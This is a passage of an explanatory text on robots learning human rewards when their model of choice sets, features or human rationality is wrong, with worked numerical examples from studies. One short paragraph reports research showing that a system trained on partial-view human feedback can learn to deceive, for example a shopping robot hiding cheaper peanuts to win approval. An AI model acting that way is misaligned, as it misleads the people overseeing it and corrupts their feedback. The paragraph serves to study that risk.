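An A2 error can help because the options the robot adds really are worse than the one the human picked. The robot is wrong to think the human rejected them, but the ranking it infers is correct. In B2, at least one of the added options is better than the human's pick, so the same reasoning gives a false ranking. A robot can't count on its error being the helpful kind. If people chose exactly as its model assumed and their goals came from its prior, using their real choice set would give the highest expected reward.

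### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The evidence that A2 helps is very weak, since the mean gain over 24 cases was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49, giving a standard error of about 0.10. Avoiding B3 is the stronger reason to use a large set. A set that includes all of the human's real options can't produce a B3 error, though it can still produce a B2 error.

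Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is so hard to control that the person always spills at least three quarters of the coffee. Suppose one demonstration spills 75%, and the robot considers two candidate reward functions with equal priors and β = 1. "Upright" loses a point for every quarter of the cup spilled, and "spill" gains a point for it.

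| Outcomes the robot thinks the person could have shown | Class | Belief in "upright" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% spilled (correct) | None | 0.73 |
| 75% | A1 | 0.50 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | B2 | 0.12 |
| 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | B3 | 0.05 |

Adding the missing 100% spill to the set changes the error from B3 to B2, but the robot still favours "spill". Removing the outcomes the person couldn't achieve helps much more. Jonnavittula and Losey prove more generally that, when the human is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too many options can at worst become certain of a false reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing.

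Jonnavittula and Losey also prove that too many options make the robot overconfident and too few make it underconfident, the reverse of what Freedman and colleagues measured. Adding an option can only rule candidates out if the human is perfectly rational, but it can also make the robot less certain if the human is noisy. For example, if the robot above assumed outcomes of 50%, 75% or 100%, its belief in "upright" would fall from 0.73 to 0.50. Noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated noisy humans in four tasks and found the same pattern as in their proofs. Their simulated people had specific limitations, such as slow reactions or a limited view, while Freedman and colleagues drew sets at random, which may account for the rest. The two papers are closer on regret, because the danger that Jonnavittula and Losey describe is a B2 error,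 which also had a positive mean regret in the gridworlds.

A robot can't just wait for people to reveal their options, because people are trying to show it good behaviour. Suppose a person in the coffee task can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, β is 5, and rewards are scaled from 0 to 1. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations. Their method therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. The person could probably have produced these alternatives with less care, and in the coffee task they spill more.

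Ten students tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The method estimated their rewards more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred its results. The study was small, and the method needs tuning for each task. Still, the results suggest that designers working with demonstrations should, by default, include worse alternatives that the person could easily have produced and be cautious about adding better ones, rather than use a large set of options.

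### Learning what people could do

Later work tries to avoid the guess or to learn the choice set from data. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers people whose controls rule out the best movements, such as a joystick that moves only some of an arm's joints at a time. The robot learns a reward for progress towards the goal instead of for the person's movements, then looks for faster ways to make that progress. On a real arm, this cut the time for a pick-and-place task from 100 seconds to 12. The method assumes that the person reaches the right goal and that nearness to it is what matters. These assumptions suit moving a block, but they are less suited to carrying a cup of coffee, because a faster route could spill it.

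A robot can also infer the choice set. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a method for inferring what an agent can do by watching it work with a partner. Among several hypotheses, the method favours the one that best predicts both the agent's actions and the partner's responses. For example, if the partner always fetches things from the high shelf, the agent may be unable to reach it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) allows for a person who plans with a simplified picture of the task, which could cover a shopper who never noticed the cheap peanuts. Both approaches need a list of possible limitations, and the true one may be missing from it, just as the true reward may be missing from Θ.

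In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show that inference can fail even when we know what people could choose from, if the options they see depend on their tastes. In their example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog 1 time in 4, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 3 times in 4. Nobody wants a fish. Most cat people see only cats and dogs, while most dog people see fish as well. In the data, people choose dogs half the time when there are no fish and 70% of the time when there are, so fish seem to make dogs more attractive. If everyone saw the same options, people would choose dogs 62.5% of the time on average, with or without fish.

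Tomlinson and colleagues find signs of the same problem in hotel bookings. A booking site shows people hotels that suit them and they pick the cheapest, so a model fitted to their choices overestimates how much they care about price. One correction gives more weight to choices from sets of hotels that a person was unlikely to see, but it requires data on the traits that determined what each person saw.

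*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) uses similar weights for products that shoppers may not have noticed. On data from an online wine shop, its method predicted purchases better than recommending popular wines did, especially for wines a customer had not bought before. But the method still counts each type of wine a customer didn't buy as less preferred than the types they bought. The weights only change how much each comparison counts, so for any one customer the method can repeat the mistake with the peanuts.

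### Preference data for language models

A developer who asks people to compare two answers from a language model knows which answers they saw, but usually doesn't let them reject both. Picking the less bad of two bad answers then looks the same as picking the better of two good ones, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities in the Boltzmann formula. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "reject all" option with a score of zero, so the denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of exp(score) over the answers. A positive score then means that people would tend to accept the answer. In a film-review task, a system that used these scores to withhold poor answers made 70% fewer false acceptances than one that always returned its highest-scoring answer. In an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, people could mark both answers as invalid,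 but Rho and Lee note that those cases were discarded before training.

The answers people see can also depend on who they are, as with the cat and dog people. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of doctors, who ask more specialised questions and so see more technical answers. Doctors also tend to like technical answers, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn that everyone likes medical jargon.

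People may also see both answers but miss the difference that matters, such as a subtle factual error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary between comparisons:

log odds of choosing the first answer = default bias + attention × true difference in reward.

An even split between two answers can mean that they are almost equally good, or that one is much better but hardly anyone noticed why. Xing proves that no amount of choice data alone can distinguish these explanations, because for any reward, some combination of attention and bias would produce the same choices.

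Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every pair. Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. C's faults are obvious next to B, but A's advantages are easy to miss. The log odds of people choosing A over B are 0.1, A over C 0.1, and B over C 0.5. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

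Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and Xing notes that it could also come from pooling different people and prompts.

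Xing recommends recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, their response times indicated the size of the difference, while their choices revealed almost nothing about it. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is less clear whether response times would be as informative for long written answers, since people may also decide quickly when they have overlooked something.

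A system trained on people's judgements may also learn to affect what they notice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that a system can learn to behave deceptively when it is trained on feedback from people who see only part of what it did. For example, a shopping robot trained on its owner's approval could get more approval by hiding the cheaper peanuts.

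## A robot arm that notices when no candidate reward explains a correction

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduces a robot that detects when none of its candidate rewards explains a correction. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman's body, and she pushes the arm away. The arm doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does track its height above the table, which her push happens to lower slightly. An ordinary learning method would infer that she wants the cup carried lower, so the arm would move closer to the table without learning to keep its distance from her.

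If the woman had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down. Pushing mostly sideways takes far more effort for the same change in height, so she looks inefficient to a robot that considers only height. She may just be clumsy, but if her behaviour looks irrational under every reward the robot considers, the true reward may not be among them.

### Inferring rationality along with the reward

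In these studies, a candidate reward is a set of weights on features, which are measurable properties of the arm's path, such as its height above the table. The researchers write it as a cost to minimise, which only reverses the sign. Robots that learn this way usually take the rationality coefficient β as given. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat β as a second unknown. After each demonstration, their robot updates a joint belief about the weights θ and β:

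P(θ, β | path) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × P(θ, β),

where P(path | θ, β) is proportional to exp(−β × cost of the path under θ).

If the demonstration looks sensible under one candidate reward, the robot's belief concentrates on that candidate and a high β. If it looks poor under every candidate, the belief shifts to low values of β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence, because it measures how well the robot can explain the person's behaviour in this situation. When the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate, the robot can flag the demonstration as poorly explained. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so the researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to make values of β comparable between candidates.

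A robot that infers β learns less from behaviour it can't explain, because a low β makes any demonstration weak evidence about the reward. This would have helped the robot in Maya's car when ordinary mornings and roadworks were equally common. It would have found a best-fitting β close to zero under both candidate rewards, speed and slowness, a sign that neither explained her choices, and it would not have become nearly certain of either one.

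Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people, who guided a seven-jointed arm, holding a cup, from a cupboard shelf past a laptop to just above a table. The robot's candidate rewards used three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Its hypothesis space included 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

The researchers first asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations, each considered on its own, made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. For one of these, the most probable β was 100, the highest value available. Two people moved the cup too close to the laptop, which lowered the most probable β for all 12 demonstrations together to about 1. The robot still identified the correct weights.

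The researchers then asked people to keep the arm away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. Its belief spread almost evenly over the 19 combinations and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

### Judging a push by its effort

A robot that someone pushes in the middle of a task has to respond at once, and updating the full joint belief takes too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from the push alone. The robot works out how the push changes the features it knows about, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them in the same way. In the 2020 version, the estimate is

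β̂ = k ÷ (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push with the same effect, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of a push, which stands for effort. The number of independent directions in which someone can push is k, and λ sets how much people care about effort. A wasteful push gives a low β̂.

Suppose people can push in only two directions, away from themselves and down, and each unit of downward push lowers the arm's path by one unit. The robot's only feature is height, k is 2 and λ is 1. The woman pushes 4 units away and 1 unit down, an effort of 4² + 1² = 17. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the path just as much with an effort of 1, which is 16 less, so β̂ is 2 ÷ (2 × 16), or about 0.06. Someone else, who does want the cup lower, pushes 1 unit down and accidentally pushes a quarter of a unit away. The extra effort is 0.25² = 0.0625, so β̂ is 2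 ÷ (2 × 0.0625), or 16.

The robot next converts β̂ into p, the probability that its features can explain the push. It does this by comparing β̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The ordinary rule for updating a feature's weight is

new weight = old weight − α × change in the feature,

where α sets the size of the steps. The cautious rule multiplies the step by a number w between 0 and 1. With a single feature,

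w = p × exp(−new weight × change) ÷ [p × exp(−new weight × change) + (1 − p) × √(ν/π) × exp(−ν × change²)].

The last term in the denominator covers the case where the change is random noise, and a larger ν means the robot expects less noise. The new weight appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot must solve for it numerically. In the table, the weight starts at 0, α is 0.5, ν is 1, and p is 0.05 for the woman's push and 0.95 for the other person's. A higher weight keeps the arm lower.

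| Push | Effort | Least effort for the same height | β̂ | New weight, ordinary rule | New weight, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 away, 1 down | 17 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 away, 1 down | 1.06 | 1 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ordinary rule gives both people the same result because both pushes lower the path by one unit. Under the cautious rule, the robot learns almost everything from the second push and much less from the first.

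### What happened when people pushed the arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. So that the purpose of each push was known, they told each person what to change: the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had had different sets of features, so the same push could be explainable with one set but not with another.

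Explainable pushes had significantly higher values of β̂ than unexplainable ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), whose values were close to zero. The values for explainable pushes varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. The unexplainable pushes still changed the features the robot knew about, so an ordinary learner would have drawn false conclusions from them.

In the main study, 12 participants, ten with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in person. Each used both the ordinary and the cautious rule, in random order and without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty path and the path they should teach, practised once, and then did two recorded rounds. When the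 robot lacked the feature, they also had to correct any new faults that its learning introduced.

The researchers measured regret as the gap between the features of the desired path and those of the arm's actual path. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious rule had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). The robot's weights also changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

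When the robot had the right feature, the cautious rule did not significantly increase regret (p = 0.9991) or the wandering of the weights (p = 0.158), though twelve participants are too few to rule out a small increase in either. The tasks also resembled those used for calibration, which matters because the method depends on calibration. Setting ν much too high or much too low turns the cautious rule back into the ordinary one.

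The benefit was limited to avoiding harm. A robot that discounts the woman's push won't lower the cup by mistake, but it also won't learn to keep away from her. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask when its confidence is low, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction and carry on. Carrying on seems worse in this example. The arm yields while she pushes it, but if it learns nothing it returns to its old path, and she would have to push it away again each time. Asking would at least let her explain.

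### Clumsy people and lucky candidates

A low β can also mean that the robot has the right candidate reward but the wrong model of how people behave. Bobu and colleagues found this when they asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best demonstration dropped straight to the table and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked more natural to them but scored as inefficient under the robot's measure. A single demonstration often left the robot uncertain about what they wanted. It identified the right weights after combining all 12 demonstrations, but the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of human choice.

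The opposite error occurs when a false candidate fits by coincidence. In another test, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths happened to stay well away from the laptop too, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter route, ignoring the laptop, and the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation of those paths. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident in the laptop explanation but still ranked it highest.

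More evidence helps only if it is varied. Suppose the robot in Maya's car infers β but sees only ordinary mornings, when she takes the slow, quiet road 7 times in 10. If the preferred road is worth one point more than the other, the robot's original prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. Lowering β to 0.85 brings the prediction of "wants slowness" down to 0.7, which matches her choices. The robot then concludes that Maya likes slow driving and is a little careless, and it passes the predictive check that would have exposed the error if β had been fixed. The lower β would be a warning only if the robot already knew how consistently she chooses.

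The larger the hypothesis space, the more likely some false candidate happens to explain what the person did. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty and expect that a robot with many candidates would need a lot of varied input to detect that all of them are wrong. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot, discussed later, applies a related check to a person's first orders.

A single β also can't show which part of a task someone neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a separate β for each feature. If a person pays no attention to the laptop, the β for that feature is near zero, and every weight on it predicts the demonstrations equally well. The robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright. It therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure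 about, and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this on a real arm after the researchers told them all the features that mattered. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed the path it planned to take. The gain depended on giving more weight to the feature the robot named. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and as many people preferred seeing the planned path as preferred having the feature named.

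### Giving control back

In shared control, a person steers a robot, often with a joystick or keyboard, and the robot guesses where they want to go and helps. If their goal isn't on its list, its help can get in the way. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, estimate a separate β for each known goal:

β̂ = t × k ÷ (2 × excess cost).

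Here t is the number of time steps so far, and k is the number of independent directions of control. The excess cost is how much worse the person's path would be than the best path to that goal, even if they moved perfectly from now on. In practice, the researchers add a constant to it so that β̂ doesn't grow without limit when someone steers almost perfectly.

The robot then blends its own movement with the person's. The person's share is 1 ÷ β̂ for the most likely goal, capped at 1. If β̂ is 4, the person supplies a quarter of the movement and the robot the rest. If β̂ is 1 or less, the person has full control.

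Zurek and colleagues compared the confidence-based robot with one that decides how much to help from its belief about which goal is right. They had a simulated arm follow the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. One of the known goals fitted the path less badly than the other, and its probability quickly rose to 1. A robot that relied on this probability would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. But β̂ stayed low for both known goals, so the confidence-based robot would have left the person in control.

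Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, then steered the simulated arm from a keyboard. The researchers compared the new method with no help and with an older method that helps more as the arm approaches the predicted goal. For a known goal, the new method did about as well as the older one and better than no help. In two tasks that the robot didn't know, reaching a new goal and pouring from a cup, people used less effort with the new method than with the older one (p = 0.0005) and there was less error (p = 0.005). The new method's results were close to those with no help, as they should be when the robot hands over control. With the older method, some people couldn't pour because the arm kept pulling them towards the wrong goal.

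Each person then gave five demonstrations of each unfamiliar task, and the robot learned a new cost function from them. With this help, both tasks took less effort than with no help, but people did not reach the new goal more accurately. Zurek and colleagues warn that the robot could still mistake a very erratic operator with a familiar goal for someone with a new one. In shared control, the person would then get less help. The mistake would be harder to deal with in a robot that works alone, because nobody is at the controls to take over.

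### Teaching the missing feature

Demonstrating the whole task again is a slow way to teach the arm to stay away from a laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks for a "feature trace" when β̂ is low. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature no longer matters.

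A neural network learns the feature from the traces. The feature's value should fall along each trace, so every pair of points on a trace provides a comparison. A trace with 39 points, the average in the main experiment, gives 741 comparisons. The network also learns to assign similar values to the starts of all traces, and similar values to their ends. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

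An expert taught a real arm three features this way: distance from a laptop, distance from the table, and personal space around a human. With equal numbers of traces and demonstrations, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true rewards than those a neural network learned from demonstrations of the whole task, even though the demonstrations contained more data points.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the same three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than random and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards built with these features also beat rewards learned from the expert's demonstrations on the physical arm, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the final weights.

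Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether someone who has just pushed a robot away could work out what bothered them and teach the robot that feature. They also expect abstract features such as comfort to be hard to demonstrate. The robot must also be able to measure whatever the feature depends on. Maya could teach her car about noise by driving from a loud street to a quiet one, but only if the car had a microphone or a map of traffic noise. In a longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people teach each feature separately before demonstrating how to combine them.

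### Saying what is missing

The woman in the first example could also tell the arm, "Stay away from me." Several recent methods use language models to turn such remarks into information about the reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the robot's situation matter for an instruction. This helps the robot choose between rewards that explain the same demonstrations, such as a reward for staying away from the laptop and one for staying away from the person.

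*QuickLAP* (2025) combines spoken or written remarks with physical corrections. In a simple test with a robot arm, the average error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and language. Language alone did about as well, at 0.043, but the language model's prompt also described the push, so this doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses missing features with a method called FLEX. A language model reads a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and judges whether the robot's existing features can explain it. If they can't, the model proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. FLEX uses the language model's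 judgement, rather than a low β, to detect a missing feature.

The researchers tested FLEX in seven simulated navigation problems, scoring the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature set at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, and the lowest score was on the problem that only required adding a feature.

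In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features, for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers chose the preferences that participants had to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

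A language model can easily guess these preferences. The researchers say that FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. If someone wants the cup kept away from an old wooden bowl because it belonged to their grandmother, the language model may treat the bowl as irrelevant. It may also propose a plausible feature that isn't the one the person meant. Checking β̂ again with the new feature could catch some of these errors, because a push that still looks wasteful suggests the robot hasn't found the right explanation.

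## A wrong model of how the human chooses: literal and teaching demonstrators

People who trace a missing feature for a robot arm know they are teaching it. Someone who loads a dishwasher while a robot watches may be teaching too, or may only want clean dishes, and the robot often can't tell which. People often act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just doing it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cook who makes a point of washing their hands thoroughly after touching raw chicken because a beginner is watching.

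In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call these two kinds of behaviour literal and pedagogic. A literal human just does the task. A pedagogic human picks actions that inform the robot, assuming the robot takes her to be literal. A literal robot interprets every action as if the human were literal, and a pedagogic robot interprets it as teaching. A robot that makes the wrong assumption assigns the wrong likelihoods to the human's actions, even if the true reward is among its candidates.

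### Which mistake costs more

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether the grass is off limits by watching someone walk to a goal. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

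Suppose the robot starts out 50–50 on whether the grass is off limits and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot's belief that the grass is off limits rises to 2/3, because a literal human would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking to the goal, that certainty is unfounded. A literal robot that watches a teacher makes the milder mistake of learning less than it could.

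To quantify these mistakes, suppose the robot gets 1 point for treating the grass correctly and loses 1 for treating it wrongly. Asking first always gives the right answer but takes up someone's time, so the robot gets 0.5 points if it asks. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot expects only a third of a point from guessing, so it asks, while the pedagogic robot has no reason to.

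| Human | Robot | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.625 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in any game where human and robot share a payoff. No robot does better with a pedagogic human than the pedagogic robot, so the literal robot can at most tie with it. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well together as the literal robot and a literal human. No robot does better with a literal human than the literal robot, so the pedagogic robot can at most tie with it there. The human doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as her teaching does no harm.

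Milli and Dragan conclude from this ranking that the literal assumption is safer, but the ranking alone doesn't show this. It compares a literal robot with a pedagogic human to a pedagogic robot with a literal human, so part of the gap comes from the human's teaching. A designer has to choose one robot without knowing which kind of human will use it. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot scores 0.25 points more than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.125 points less with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than a third of people teach.

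### People who were asked to teach

To test this with real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions, and all sixty knew which tiles were safe. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points of a second person, who would watch their moves to learn which tiles were safe and then move through a different grid.

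The first group took efficient routes. People in the teaching group wandered through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked in loops where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard algorithm, which assumes nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from the teaching group.

Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot picked the right reward out of the eight. The pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers, as the theory predicts. But with teachers, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot, which the theory rules out if people teach as the model assumes. In simulations with teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

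Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching at all. The literal model fit 89.7% of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

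Milli and Dragan also simulated people who mix the literal and pedagogic styles, choosing each move from the pedagogic model with some probability. When they fitted one probability to the whole group, 0.5, the pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate. When they fitted a separate probability to each person, its accuracy was 90%, so differences between people reduced its accuracy more than mixing the two styles did. Even at 90%, it would have beaten the literal robot. The rest of the shortfall must come from habits that neither model captures, and Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer a literal robot.

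### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic robot a better model of teachers did not improve its performance, even though this mixed model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Suppose three people want reward A, and two of them go left and one goes straight on. Six people want reward B, and two of them go straight on and four go right. An accurate model matches these frequencies. A skewed model matches them for A but has people who want B going straight on two thirds of the time. The accurate model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the skewed model does. But if the robot starts at 50–50 between A and B and sees someone go straight on, it stays at 50–50 with the accurate model,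 while with the skewed model it raises its belief in B to 2/3. Two of the three people who go straight on do want B. Over all nine people, the probability that the robot gives to the full set of correct rewards is 0.148 with the skewed model and 0.125 with the accurate one.

The skewed model does better here because the prior is also wrong. B is twice as common as A, and the error about behaviour happens to cancel the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also have scored 0.148.

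That can't be what happened in the grid experiment, where all eight rewards were equally common. Bayes' rule allows another explanation:

log P(action | reward) = log P(reward | action) + log P(action) − log P(reward).

The left side measures prediction, and the first term on the right measures inference. A model can therefore predict better just by knowing which actions are common overall. A model that expects teachers to walk in loops will predict many loops correctly but may still misread which colours the teachers mean to recommend.

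### A prior that a literal robot cannot be talked out of

The literal assumption causes a separate problem when the robot starts with a strong belief in the wrong goal. In a task that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, a human and a robot build one of two four-block shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the last.

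Suppose the human wants the low shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability of b. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a perfectly rational person who wanted the low shape would always do this, while one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, because she could equally well start with the top. Bayes' rule gives

P(low | side) = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

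Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because assuming a more rational human can't push the belief any higher. The ceiling is 0.33 when b is 0.2, and reaches one half only when b is 1/3. A literal robot that starts with more than 2/3 belief in the tall shape therefore still favours it after the human's move, and puts the last block on top. The human gets the tall shape whatever she does. If she placed her own block on top instead, which would be a mistake for anyone who wanted the low shape, the robot would become certain that she wanted the tall one and complete it with a block at the side.

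A robot that expects teaching can escape this. It assumes the human anticipates how a somewhat noisy literal robot would respond. With b at 0.2 and the literal robot's β at 1, that robot would answer a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. A human who wants the low shape should therefore start at the side, which gives her a chance of getting it. A human who wants the tall shape should start with the top, because the literal robot would then finish correctly 88% of the time instead of 66%. Because the two goals now call for different first moves, a side block from a perfectly rational human proves that she wants the low shape, however unlikely the robot thought that was. A noisier human gives weaker evidence, and with these numbers her β would have to be about 2.7 before the robot favored the low shape.

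Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for tasks like this, where the human gives up nothing by teaching and each goal has its own signal. In response to the worry that such robots are fragile, they argue that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of the human is accurate.

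Their tests are narrower, consisting only of computed curves for this one task, over a range of priors and values of β, with no human participants. The curves show how strongly the robot believes the person wants the low shape after she places a block at the side. They leave out the literal person who wants the tall shape and puts her block at the side because either place will do. A robot that expects teaching would misread her and build the low shape.

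With literal people and a prior of 0.2 on the low shape, the literal robot always builds the tall one. If the prior is accurate, it satisfies 80% of people. The robot that expects teaching satisfies 60%, made up of everyone who wants the low shape and half of those who want the tall one. If half of people actually want the low shape, the literal robot satisfies 50% and the other robot 75%. The robot that expects teaching satisfies more people whenever over a third of them want the low shape, so its advantage with people who don't teach depends on the prior being badly wrong. People who know the code can steer this robot whatever its prior, though others may steer it by accident.

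### How far an error in the human model spreads

People also depart from a robot's model of them in ways other than teaching. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how large an error in the inferred reward a small error in the human model can cause. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their robot picks the single reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

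In the worst case, a tiny error in the robot's model of the human can make it infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose a robot learns from thermostat settings, and people who like a warm room have a rare quirk of typing in exactly 18.314 degrees. The quirk is so rare that a model without it is almost perfect. But if a robot with that model sees 18.314, it will infer that the person likes a cool room, even though that exact setting is evidence of the opposite. Hong and colleagues prove that, whenever actions are continuous, it is possible to construct a human like this for any set of observations and any assumed model. The squared error in the inferred reward is then more than half the largest squared difference between any two candidate rewards. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the observed actions.

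They also prove a reassuring result for people whose behaviour varies smoothly with what they want:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

The condition is strong log-concavity. For both the real human and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, increasing chocolate's reward further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

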